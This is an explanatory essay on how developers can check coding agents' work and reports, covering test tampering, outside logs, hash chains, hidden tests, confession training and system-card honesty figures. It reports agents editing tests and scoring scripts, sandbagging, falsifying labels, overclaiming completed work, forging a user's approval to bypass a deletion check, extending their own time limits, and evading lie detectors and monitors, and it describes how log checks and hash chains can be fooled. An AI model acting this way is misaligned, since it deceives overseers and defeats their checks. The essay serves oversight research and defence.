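An agent can tamper with tests in more ways than the table suggests. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, counts edits to the test itself as tampering, along with changes to sample data, stored reference outputs and markers that skip a test. In the shop's case, an agent could keep the test for a €50 order but change the expected delivery charge from €0 to €4.95, and the faulty code would pass.

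The developer can rearrange the task so that the decision to merge rests on records the agent couldn't alter:

1. Before the work starts, a colleague writes some extra tests and stores them where the agent has no access.
2. While the agent works, a program outside the harness logs its messages and actions.
3. The agent uploads its change to a server that refuses to alter old versions.
4. The server copies that version to a clean machine, restores the original test files and runs both sets of tests.
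5. The developer reads the server's results and the changed code, and uses the agent's summary only as a guide to where to look.

### Logs from outside the harness

The harness's log is better evidence than the agent's summary, but usually nobody outside the harness confirms it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine the code of 16 agent frameworks. The model found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and a model from another company reached the same conclusion.

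A log can be incomplete even when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and requested a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The log still looked complete. SWE-agent dropped replies for this reason or a similar one in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

Dai and colleagues found the gaps because they kept a second log outside the harness. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program started and every file changed. Comparing this log with the harness's own in both directions shows what the harness left out and what it added. For 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers fixed the rules for this comparison in advance. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations they had planted in copies of the records. It raised no false alarms on the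 unaltered records, though it correctly reported SWE-agent's missing replies.

Careful reading was a poor substitute. In a test on a different set of 115 altered records, where readers saw only the harness's version, the best model noticed about half of the alterations and a panel of people noticed 37%.

The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to slip invented passages past them. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text, but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line change to the rules stopped every attempt in the next round, but the new rule also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

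The second log needs modest storage, at least 1.08 times that of the records it checks. In practice it took 2.78 times as much because the researchers kept every rewritten copy of some files. But the tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for days. The log also shows only that an agent made a statement, not that the statement was correct. Models that read the log along with the harness's record were no better at identifying the fault the agent had been working on.

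Records kept outside an agent's control can show whether it cheated. To decide whether agents had exploited weaknesses in their tasks, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, used records from the system that runs and scores the tests. Their verdicts were right 96% of the time, compared with 36% for a language model that saw only the agent's transcript and the result. They gave no verdict in 18 of 144 runs. The advantage would probably be smaller on other tasks, because they picked ones where the decision depended on such records. The full analysis cost $5 to $10 per run.

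An outside log must also cover every relevant action. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. One server logs approvals, and all outgoing email passes through a gateway that logs deliveries. If the gateway delivered an email that has no entry on the approval server, the claim is false, even if the agent's own log shows that somebody clicked "confirm". If the approval server has lost its log for the hour when the email was sent, Zhao treats the question as undecidable. Similarly, a developer who can't find the log of a test run shouldn't assume that the tests passed.

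### What a hash chain proves

Somebody could still edit an outside log later, but a hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and changing a single character of the text produces a different code. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash is calculated from both its content and that earlier hash, so an edited entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' work, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Git, the most common version-control software, links saved versions in the same way.

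Here is a log with three entries and invented, much shortened fingerprints:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran tests: 3 failed | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Edited delivery code | 7c1e | b209 |
| 3 | Ran tests: 0 failed | b209 | 4fd3 |

If somebody changes entry 1 to "0 failed", its fingerprint becomes, say, 91aa. Entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. The forger could also recalculate entries 2 and 3. The chain would then be consistent again but would no longer end in 4fd3, so only someone who had kept a copy of 4fd3 elsewhere would notice. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, therefore lets operators store the latest fingerprint outside the system. That copy would also reveal the deletion of entry 3, even though the remaining two entries would still form a valid chain.

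Another protection is to mix a secret key into each fingerprint, so that a forger without the key can't calculate valid ones. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a chain of these fingerprints exposed all 500 trial alterations, which included deleted, reordered and forged entries. This result is expected from the mathematics, but it would not hold if the agent could read the key on the machine where it works.

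A hash chain proves that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true. If the harness had written "0 failed" in entry 1 when three tests had failed, the chain would still be valid. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness with a hash chain omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but comparison with the outside log exposed every omission and invention.

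### Tests the agent can't see or edit

Restoring the original test files before the final run defeats simple tampering, as it did in CAISI's evaluations. But it does nothing against code rigged to return the answers the tests expect.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured how much access to the tests matters in coding tasks. Its tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered agents' scores on the normal versions of the tasks, presumably because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. With read-only tests, honest performance recovered and agents couldn't edit the files, but they could still write code tailored to the particular test cases.

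A developer can avoid this trade-off by giving the agent one set of tests and keeping another hidden. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests checked features in combination. For the shop, one visible test might check the €50 threshold and another the discount codes, while a hidden test checks an order that a discount code reduces from €52 to €47.

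Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers had it search for solutions. The gap was usually larger for bigger programs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those that needed more than 25,000. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" had memorised the test inputs.

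The hidden tests show that the code is faulty, which is enough reason to reject it, but they don't show that the agent cheated. An agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap, and weaker models did have larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the whole gap "reward hacking".

Hidden tests can also miss cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) notes that agents often combine a partly general solution with code written for the visible tests, and so pass many of the hidden ones. It therefore treats failing even one hidden test as suspicious and has a person review the case. Hidden material must also be kept where agents can't access it. CAISI discovered that agents had found one task's answer in a settings file it had accidentally left accessible to them.

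Running the tests on a separate machine blocks more ways of cheating. Zheng and colleagues collected 419 episodes of cheating from 178 task set-ups and worked out which ones various protections would have made impossible. The most effective protection was a separate test environment that accepts only the files the agent is supposed to submit. In four of seven categories of weakness, including access to hidden answers and control over files that the tests rely on, it would have protected 82% to 95% of the vulnerable set-ups.

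A separate environment did not help with two other categories: tests too weak to show whether the agent had done the work, and test programs that give a pass when something goes wrong. These flaws are in the tests themselves, so they remain wherever the tests run. The percentages are estimates from past runs, and agents facing these protections might have found other ways to cheat.

### Repeating the work

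A principal can also rerun the finished product on the original inputs and see whether it produces the reported result, as the developer in the "All clean" case could have done with the code checker.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested agents that trained small machine-learning models and could edit the script that scored them. Agents tampered with the scoring in half of the runs. When the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy of the script outside the agent's workspace, no tampering succeeded, but the median run took 25% to 31% longer.

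The 50% rate at which agents changed the scoring script is not a good guide to current agents. Atinafu and Cohen used TinyLlama and Qwen, two open models that are weak by today's standards, and ran two agent designs equally often. The rate was exactly 50% for both models, so one design may have changed the script every time and the other never. The finding that the protection works is more dependable, because an agent can't change a file it can't reach. But it protects only the scoring. In separate trials with scripted attacks, the attacker could still train its model on the test answers every time, until the researchers also blocked access to the answers.

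Repeating a calculation may also confirm a misleading result. If an agent trains 50 models and reports only the best, rerunning that one from the same random starting point will give the same score. The principal would have to use new starting points to find out whether the agent had been lucky. Repeating all of a project that took many hours of computing may be impractical, so it makes sense to start with the results that matter most to the decision.

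### Linking claims to runs

An agent can report a genuine result from the wrong run. In the shop's case, the agent might run the tests, make one more edit and then report that all tests pass. To catch this, the developer can require every such claim to include the number of the test run and the fingerprint of the code version tested. If the fingerprint doesn't match the version up for merging, the tests were run on different code.

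Research papers are harder to check this way because they contain many numbers, and agents rarely label each number with its source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tries to find the source afterwards. It searches the agent's result files for each number and compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files. It then repeats the search with ten slightly different wrong values. The program certifies a number only if the labels match well enough and none of the wrong values has an equally good match.

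For example, one paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the program certified that number because a result file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That number appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify it. A human annotator agreed that it came from the wrong source.

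People who checked the certified numbers could trace 78 of 85 to the right result. A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Because the certifying program is more cautious, it certified only 23% of the numbers. More than half of those it didn't certify were traceable, so a missing certificate is a reason to look further, not evidence that a claim is false.

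A language model given the same evidence accepted almost all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. The program accepted 7 of the unsupported ones. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable.

All these checks compare the agent's paper with files that the agent's own code produced. An invented number would probably pass them if the agent had also put it in a result file under a suitable label. To rule that out, the principal has to rerun the experiment or have an outside system save the results as the experiment produces them.

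### Inspecting some tasks in full

Some failures will get through all of these checks. The code may pass every test and still do something the developer didn't want, because nobody thought to test for it. A person who reads the request, the code and the full log can notice this, but few teams have time to do that for every change.

Developers can inspect a random sample of the agent's changes, choosing it only after the agent has finished. As with the German transplant audits, this can show whether a problem is common but easily misses a rare one. If 5 of 200 merged changes are seriously faulty and a developer inspects 20 at random, the developer has about a 59% chance of seeing none of the five.

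The inspector should read the whole log. In the cheating episodes that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%, usually after legitimate work. An inspector who read only the opening steps and the final answer would have missed many of these episodes.

### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording ..." throughout their lifetime. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, such as lifts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026,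 amended the original timetable partly because the technical standards were late.

Most coding agents will fall outside both lists. Where the duty applies, a log that the harness writes about itself could meet Article 12's basic requirement, though the log may be incomplete or false. Zhao also points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

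*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* raises a different objection, that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss failures in how people delegate work to AI systems and oversee them. For example, a log might record that a manager approved a decision, but not that the manager had misunderstood what the system was supposed to check. More detailed logs would help only partly, since no log can show what somebody understood.

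### When the agent can influence the sensors

A clean machine can test whether the shop charges the right delivery fee, but physical tasks may offer no such test. Suppose an AI agent runs a warehouse and has to keep the stock dry, and the owner sees only the readings from humidity sensors. If the agent also controls the heating, it could warm the air around the sensors and leave the rest of the building damp. The sensors would still work correctly, and the log would be accurate. People in China did something similar when they sprayed water in front of air-quality monitors.

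Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center analysed this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while the diamond's owners watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI might know that the diamond was gone, so the owners would like to train it to answer questions truthfully from what it knows.

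The owners can train the system only on questions whose answers they can check. On those questions, a system that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the camera, so training rewards both equally. The two systems differ only when the camera is misleading, which is when the owners most need the truth. The report considered a series of training methods and described a way each might fail.

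In 2023, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four text datasets, each with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. Models had to distinguish cases where the outcome was real from cases where tampering had made every measurement positive. The researchers could also use simpler examples known to be free of tampering. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but were far from perfect.

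In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. A simple classifier could often still recover the right answer from the models' internal activity. It closed 89% of the gap in accuracy scores between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to build it. This is encouraging, but the researchers had created the errors themselves and knew when they would occur. A model trained against such a classifier might also learn to evade it, as some models did with the lie detectors used in their training.

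Dai and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, a second sensor. They made a harness change a failing test result to a pass before either the model or the harness's record received it. The outside log of messages then contained the false result, and a model that read the log believed it. But the second sensor, an outside log of programs, had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, with no false alarms in 14 unaltered runs.

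The remedy worked because the harness could not alter the exit code in the outside log. The warehouse owner could similarly install humidity sensors in places the agent doesn't know about, or send somebody to open a few boxes.

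## Can an AI agent be trained to report honestly on itself?

Outside checks find only what somebody thought to look for. The agent took part in all of the work, so it may know of a shortcut that no test or log would expose. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), two judge models examined 467 episodes in which agents had cheated on tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification. In 454 of them (97%), both judges found that the agent had recognised the conflict in its written reasoning. How often agents told the user varied widely between models. One agent, running on Qwen3.7-Plus, edited the test file because "a human auditor should understand that the fix was necessary", but it submitted no report.

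Reading a report also takes much less time than redoing the work. If the agent in the online shop wrote "I changed the expected delivery charge in the test", the developer could confirm it in seconds. Without that sentence, the developer might have to read every changed file to find the edit.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to volunteer such information. Each round of training has five steps:

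1. The model answers a request, and a grader rewards the answer for correctness, helpfulness and other qualities.
2. A system message asks the model for a second output, the confession.
3. In the confession, the model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including implicit ones. It assesses whether the answer followed each one and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
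4. A separate reward model (a model that assigns scores during training) scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
5. That score trains only the confession. Admitting a violation has no effect on the reward for the answer.

The last step removes most of the reason to lie. A model that cheated keeps the reward for cheating whether or not it confesses, so it gains nothing by hiding the cheating. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, compares this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds of the crime.

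OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. It then ran stress tests that differed from the training tasks and were designed to provoke rule-breaking, cheating and invented facts. On average across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time.

As OpenAI words it, the 4.4% is a share of all answers, so it is lower than the share of violations that the model hid. That share would be about 7% if the model broke instructions in 60% of its answers, and 22% if it broke them in only 20%. The stress tests were also meant to provoke misbehaviour, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would hide violations in ordinary work.

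According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about deception but less so about overclaiming, which often comes from poor checking. The agent that relied on the faulty database routine, for example, would not have known it had anything to confess.

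Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a slightly improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the behaviour and admit that it had broken an instruction. But training made a full confession less likely on one test, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. This gave it a reason to fail on purpose, known as sandbagging. When it didn't confess fully, it usually admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the threshold, which was the important part for a developer to know.

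OpenAI called the method a proof of concept and used relatively little computing power and data. No outside group appears to have published a replication by early December 2026, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that any released model uses confessions.

### What the honesty grader can find out

The reward model in step 4 has to rate whether a confession is true, and its ratings can be wrong. Training might therefore reward confessions that the model rates as true instead of ones that are true. If the ratings were always right, the developer could penalise the violation directly and would not need a confession.

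OpenAI tested this by using a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The answers got higher scores as their true accuracy fell. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

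Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing the odds. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Faking is then more likely to be rewarded. If a false confession would also fool the grader half the time, a true confession is more likely to be rewarded as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy if the model can point to the line where it cheated, and more blatant cheating is easier to prove.

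The same comparison shows where the method could fail. Suppose an agent has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the grader would notice only 1% of the time. A denial would then pass 99% of the time. If the grader misunderstood an honest confession 5% of the time, the confession would pass only 95% of the time, and training would favour the denial. The agent could still look candid by confessing to a few trivial faults.

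Critics have pointed out that this is the vault problem again, because a model that predicts what the grader will believe earns at least as much reward as one that reports honestly. The word-count experiment doesn't settle this, because even a grader that counts poorly can check a single sentence once the model has pointed it out. A defender of confessions can reply that the model can seldom predict exactly what the grader will notice, so honest reporting is safer. That seems right for current models and crude shortcuts, but it becomes less convincing as models get better at predicting their graders.

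Another approach is to train on questions where the developer already knows the truth and hope that the honesty carries over. There is some evidence that it can. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests, which their training had not covered. The paper's own method puts the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that is switched off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore can't make the model worse at that work, whereas training on confessions might. But someone still has to judge the reporter's honesty during training.

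### Penalising the misreports that are caught

A developer could instead penalise the false reports that a detector catches. The model can then reduce its penalties either by becoming honest or by misreporting in ways the detector misses. Detections fall in both cases, so the fall alone doesn't show which one happened.

In the lie-detector experiments described earlier, some models learned to evade the detector, which was possible partly because it had flaws. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* reports that the detector mostly responded to whether a statement was true, but also relied to some extent on irrelevant features. The researchers misled it with a handwritten answer, though they analysed only one example this way.

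*hacktrace* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers trained it on coding problems and penalised it according to a cheating score based on self-reports. After training, average cheating was about 5% or less in every version of the experiment. At the start, the score had a 0.978 chance of ranking a random cheating attempt above a random honest one. This stayed above 0.9 in most versions, so the model had not learned to evade the score. It fell to 0.86 and 0.78 in two of the three versions that penalised only scores above a threshold, as one would expect if the model had learned to cheat while keeping its score low.

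Suppressing cheating could also reduce how many problems the model solved honestly. One version stopped cheating altogether but honestly solved only 2.7% of the problems, compared with 26.2% for another version that cheated on 0.5%.

### Do newer models misreport less?

AI companies publish a system card describing each major model's safety tests. Recent cards report large improvements in how honestly agents describe their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, covers every Claude model since Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The consultancy Digital Applied's article *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes another comparison from an Anthropic card published in June.

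| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes in which the final report clearly contradicts the work (Anthropic) | 0.59% (Opus 4.6) | 0.18% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Dishonest summaries of coding work (Anthropic, quoted by Digital Applied) | 65.2% (Sonnet 4.6) | 4.6% (Fable 5) |
| Misleading final reports on selected coding tasks (OpenAI) | 4 times Astra's rate (GPT-5.6 Sol) | GPT-6 Astra |
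| Failure to admit that a search tool was unavailable (OpenAI) | 10 times Astra's rate (GPT-5.6 Sol) | GPT-6 Astra |
| Simulated coding tasks with a minor flag, such as overclaiming success (OpenAI) | 19.46% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 13.62% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The figures in the first row are lower bounds, because Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. The decline also hasn't been steady. Models released between Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 ranged from 0.16% to 0.30% on the same training environments, so Mythos 5.1 does not have the lowest rate.

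Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models. It scored about the same as other recent models on leaving out important facts and on failing to disclose its own bad or lazy work. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, so we would expect these results if training mostly removed the misreports that are easiest to catch, but they don't prove that it did.

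Some of the remaining failures are serious. In internal use at Anthropic, a check required the user's explicit approval before Fable 5.1 could carry out a destructive operation, but the model itself wrote the record of that approval. It quoted the user as saying "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written. Anthropic found such attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

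OpenAI's comparison also makes Astra look somewhat better than it is, because GPT-5.6 Sol was a weak baseline. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. In its card for that model, which Transformer quotes, OpenAI wrote that "it is important for users to supervise the agent's work" on long tasks.

Some of the drop in minor flags may also reflect misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitor could no longer detect. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulated tasks by having the monitor read the model's written reasoning, and it reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning.

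Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When asked afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person. But Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

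Results from outside the companies are worse. Smyth and colleagues asked several models to review collections of files. Fable 5, with its 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries, left 53 of 100 reviews incomplete and falsely claimed that 39 of those 53 were complete. The two tests measure different things, so both figures can be right. Newer models probably misreport less on the kinds of task their developers test, but a developer shouldn't assume that the improvement extends to a new kind of task.

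### Asking for evidence in the prompt

A developer could prompt an agent to support every claim in its report with a file, a log entry or a test run, which is much cheaper than retraining the model. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether such a prompt makes reports more accurate.

The closest evidence is mixed. Smyth and colleagues asked every agent to state how it had scoped its review, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. Apollo had more success with a prompt that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. With that prompt, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. About 34 runs would have had false labels at the original rate, so chance can't explain the difference, but that rate was already very low. OpenAI includes a standard instruction against deceptive reporting in its own products, but it ran its deception tests without the instruction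 and doesn't say in the card how much it helps.

Requiring agents to give evidence for their claims could be worthwhile even if it didn't make them more honest, because claims with references are quicker to check. The developer still has to look up the references, since an agent that would invent a result could also invent its source.

### How far to rely on a self-report

An admission deserves more trust than a clean report. An agent seldom gains by admitting to something it didn't do, and the developer can use an admission to find the problem. A clean report could mean that nothing went wrong, that the agent didn't notice a problem, or that it noticed one and didn't report it. In OpenAI's stress tests, 4.4% of all answers came with a false clean report. If half of all reports had been clean, roughly one clean report in 11 would have been false.

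Trained self-reports are therefore most useful for deciding what to inspect first. They could also reveal a kind of shortcut that nobody had thought to test for, and the developer could then write a test for it. But Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a confession's fixed questions may miss some problems, which they think a model's free-form reasoning is more likely to reveal.

How a company uses confessions could also make them less reliable. The model has a reason to hide violations if admitting them is penalized. Admissions could again be penalized, in effect, if the company later removed every confessed shortcut from its training data or trained the next model on the work that users accepted. To keep receiving admissions, a developer should also inspect some of the reports that admit no violations, which requires outside evidence.

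## Who should check the agent, and who should check the checker?

A report that lists no violations needs an outside check, but the check is only as good as the person, firm or model doing it. Four tests help show whether a checker is independent of the agent.

| Test | Question | How a checker can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who chooses the checker? | A factory in Gujarat hires an auditor known to be lenient |
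| Reward | Who pays the checker, or supplies anything else it needs? | The auditor needs the factory's business again next year |
| Evidence | Does the checker see anything that the agent did not write or pick out? | A hospital assembles the files for its own written audit |
| Errors | Does the checker miss different things from the agent and from other checkers? | Two doctors read the same forged chart |

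Passing one test doesn't make up for failing another. The German transplant inspectors did not work for the hospitals they visited, but they would still have believed a well-forged chart.

### When the reviewer is another model

A reviewer model, which checks the work or report of another AI model, can read a whole transcript for much less than a person would cost. But the agent being reviewed often arranges the review itself. It starts a subagent, tells it what to look at and passes the verdict on to the developer. In 1.9% of one large set of public coding sessions, a judge model found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. Some of those agents claimed that a reviewing agent had given its approval when it had not.

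Relayed claims are a problem even when subagents are only helping with the work. When Smyth and colleagues left agents free to delegate, Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 file reviews and Claude Fable 5 in 44. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If a subagent wrongly says that it read 40 files and the main agent repeats this, the developer has two statements from a single source. Smyth and colleagues addressed this by collecting the subagents' own tool records as well as the main agent's, which a developer's harness could also do.

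Adding a reviewer helps only if it catches what the existing one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of false reports. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the false reports. If they miss exactly the same ones, both will miss 20%, and the extra reviewer has achieved nothing. In general, the share that gets past both is

0.2 × q

where q is the chance that one reviewer misses a false report that the other has already missed. If q is 0.5, 10% get through. A worse reviewer that misses 40% of false reports, but independently of the first, would let through only 8%. It can therefore make sense to choose a weaker reviewer that works from different evidence. The price is more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of honest reports, and these mistakes are independent, a developer who follows up every flag will investigate nearly 10% of the honest ones.

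Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard's questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither, so using a reviewer model from a different company may help less than one would hope.

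The 60% describes only the questions that both models got wrong, so it is not an estimate of q, which depends on how often one model errs when the other does. Finding a false claim in a long report is also a different task from answering a set question. But the study does show that a developer can't assume errors are independent and expect the 4%.

Models acting as judges also seem to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, as Goel, Struber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). The paper also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as models became more capable. If that continues, combining reviewer models will become less useful even as each one improves.

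Giving the judge better evidence can limit the effect of its bias. Smyth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as their judge, and the model with the lowest share of misleading reports was Opus 5, from the same family, which raises a concern about favouritism. However, the judge received a list of the files each agent had opened, calculated from the tool records, so favouritism could have affected only borderline cases, such as whether a vague sentence counted as admitting a gap. Pairing a model with an ordinary program may also work better than pairing two models, since a program that matches numbers to files has different weaknesses from a model that reads them.

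### When a person reads only the summary

A developer who reviews a coding agent's work usually passes the tests of selection and reward, since the agent neither chose nor pays them. But if the developer reads only the agent's closing summary, all the evidence comes from the agent, and the developer will miss whatever the agent overlooked or left out.

Companies often describe this arrangement as having a human in the loop. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that adding a person achieves little by itself. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In their account, people can oversee a system effectively only if they know what it can and can't do, can see its actions, can control its behaviour and have time to intervene.

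Sakana AI built the AI Scientist to automate research. When the system's experiments ran past the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A scientist who saw only the finished results would not have known that the limit had changed.

Passi and Singh also point out that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. Reviewers may also take the blame for failures they had no practical way of noticing. The report recommends that organisations using agents secure access to the relevant records and independent review of incidents, and give oversight only to people with the time, training and authority for it. Fieldwork of this kind can show how people miss failures, but not how often they do.

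There is little direct evidence on that. In the test described earlier, people caught 37% of the altered agent records when they were looking for alterations and had far more to read than a summary. The best model caught about half. If the people and the model had missed alterations independently, using both would still have let through nearly a third.

### When an AI company reports on itself

AI companies are in the same position as the surgeon or the coding agent. They build models, test them, and write the reports that governments and the public use to judge whether the companies are doing this safely.

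In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above two was plausible.

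METR, the non-profit evaluator, read the private version. Using its figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

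Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate and so not false, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. The public could not have discovered this, because only Anthropic and its chosen reviewers had the document containing the missing information.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or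 3 times would not have surprised them.

Even so, nearly all of the evidence came from the company under review. Anthropic could decline individual requests, according to Brinsa, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore compare the risk report with Anthropic's internal data but had few ways to test that data. After an earlier review of Anthropic, in 2025, METR staff wrote that their practices at the time would not withstand a developer who tried to game them, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did.

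Outside readers have much less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

The published evidence alone can't settle the question. Anthropic's combined benchmark score had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published analysis. That may be right, but outsiders can't check it.

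### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents outside evaluators as the alternative to publication, since they can see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

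This reason for redaction has merit. If METR's report had explained how Anthropic doubled its pace, competitors could have copied the methods and sped up progress everywhere, which is what the report warned about. But a company would also want to hide embarrassing evidence, and readers can't tell from a redacted page which motive applied.

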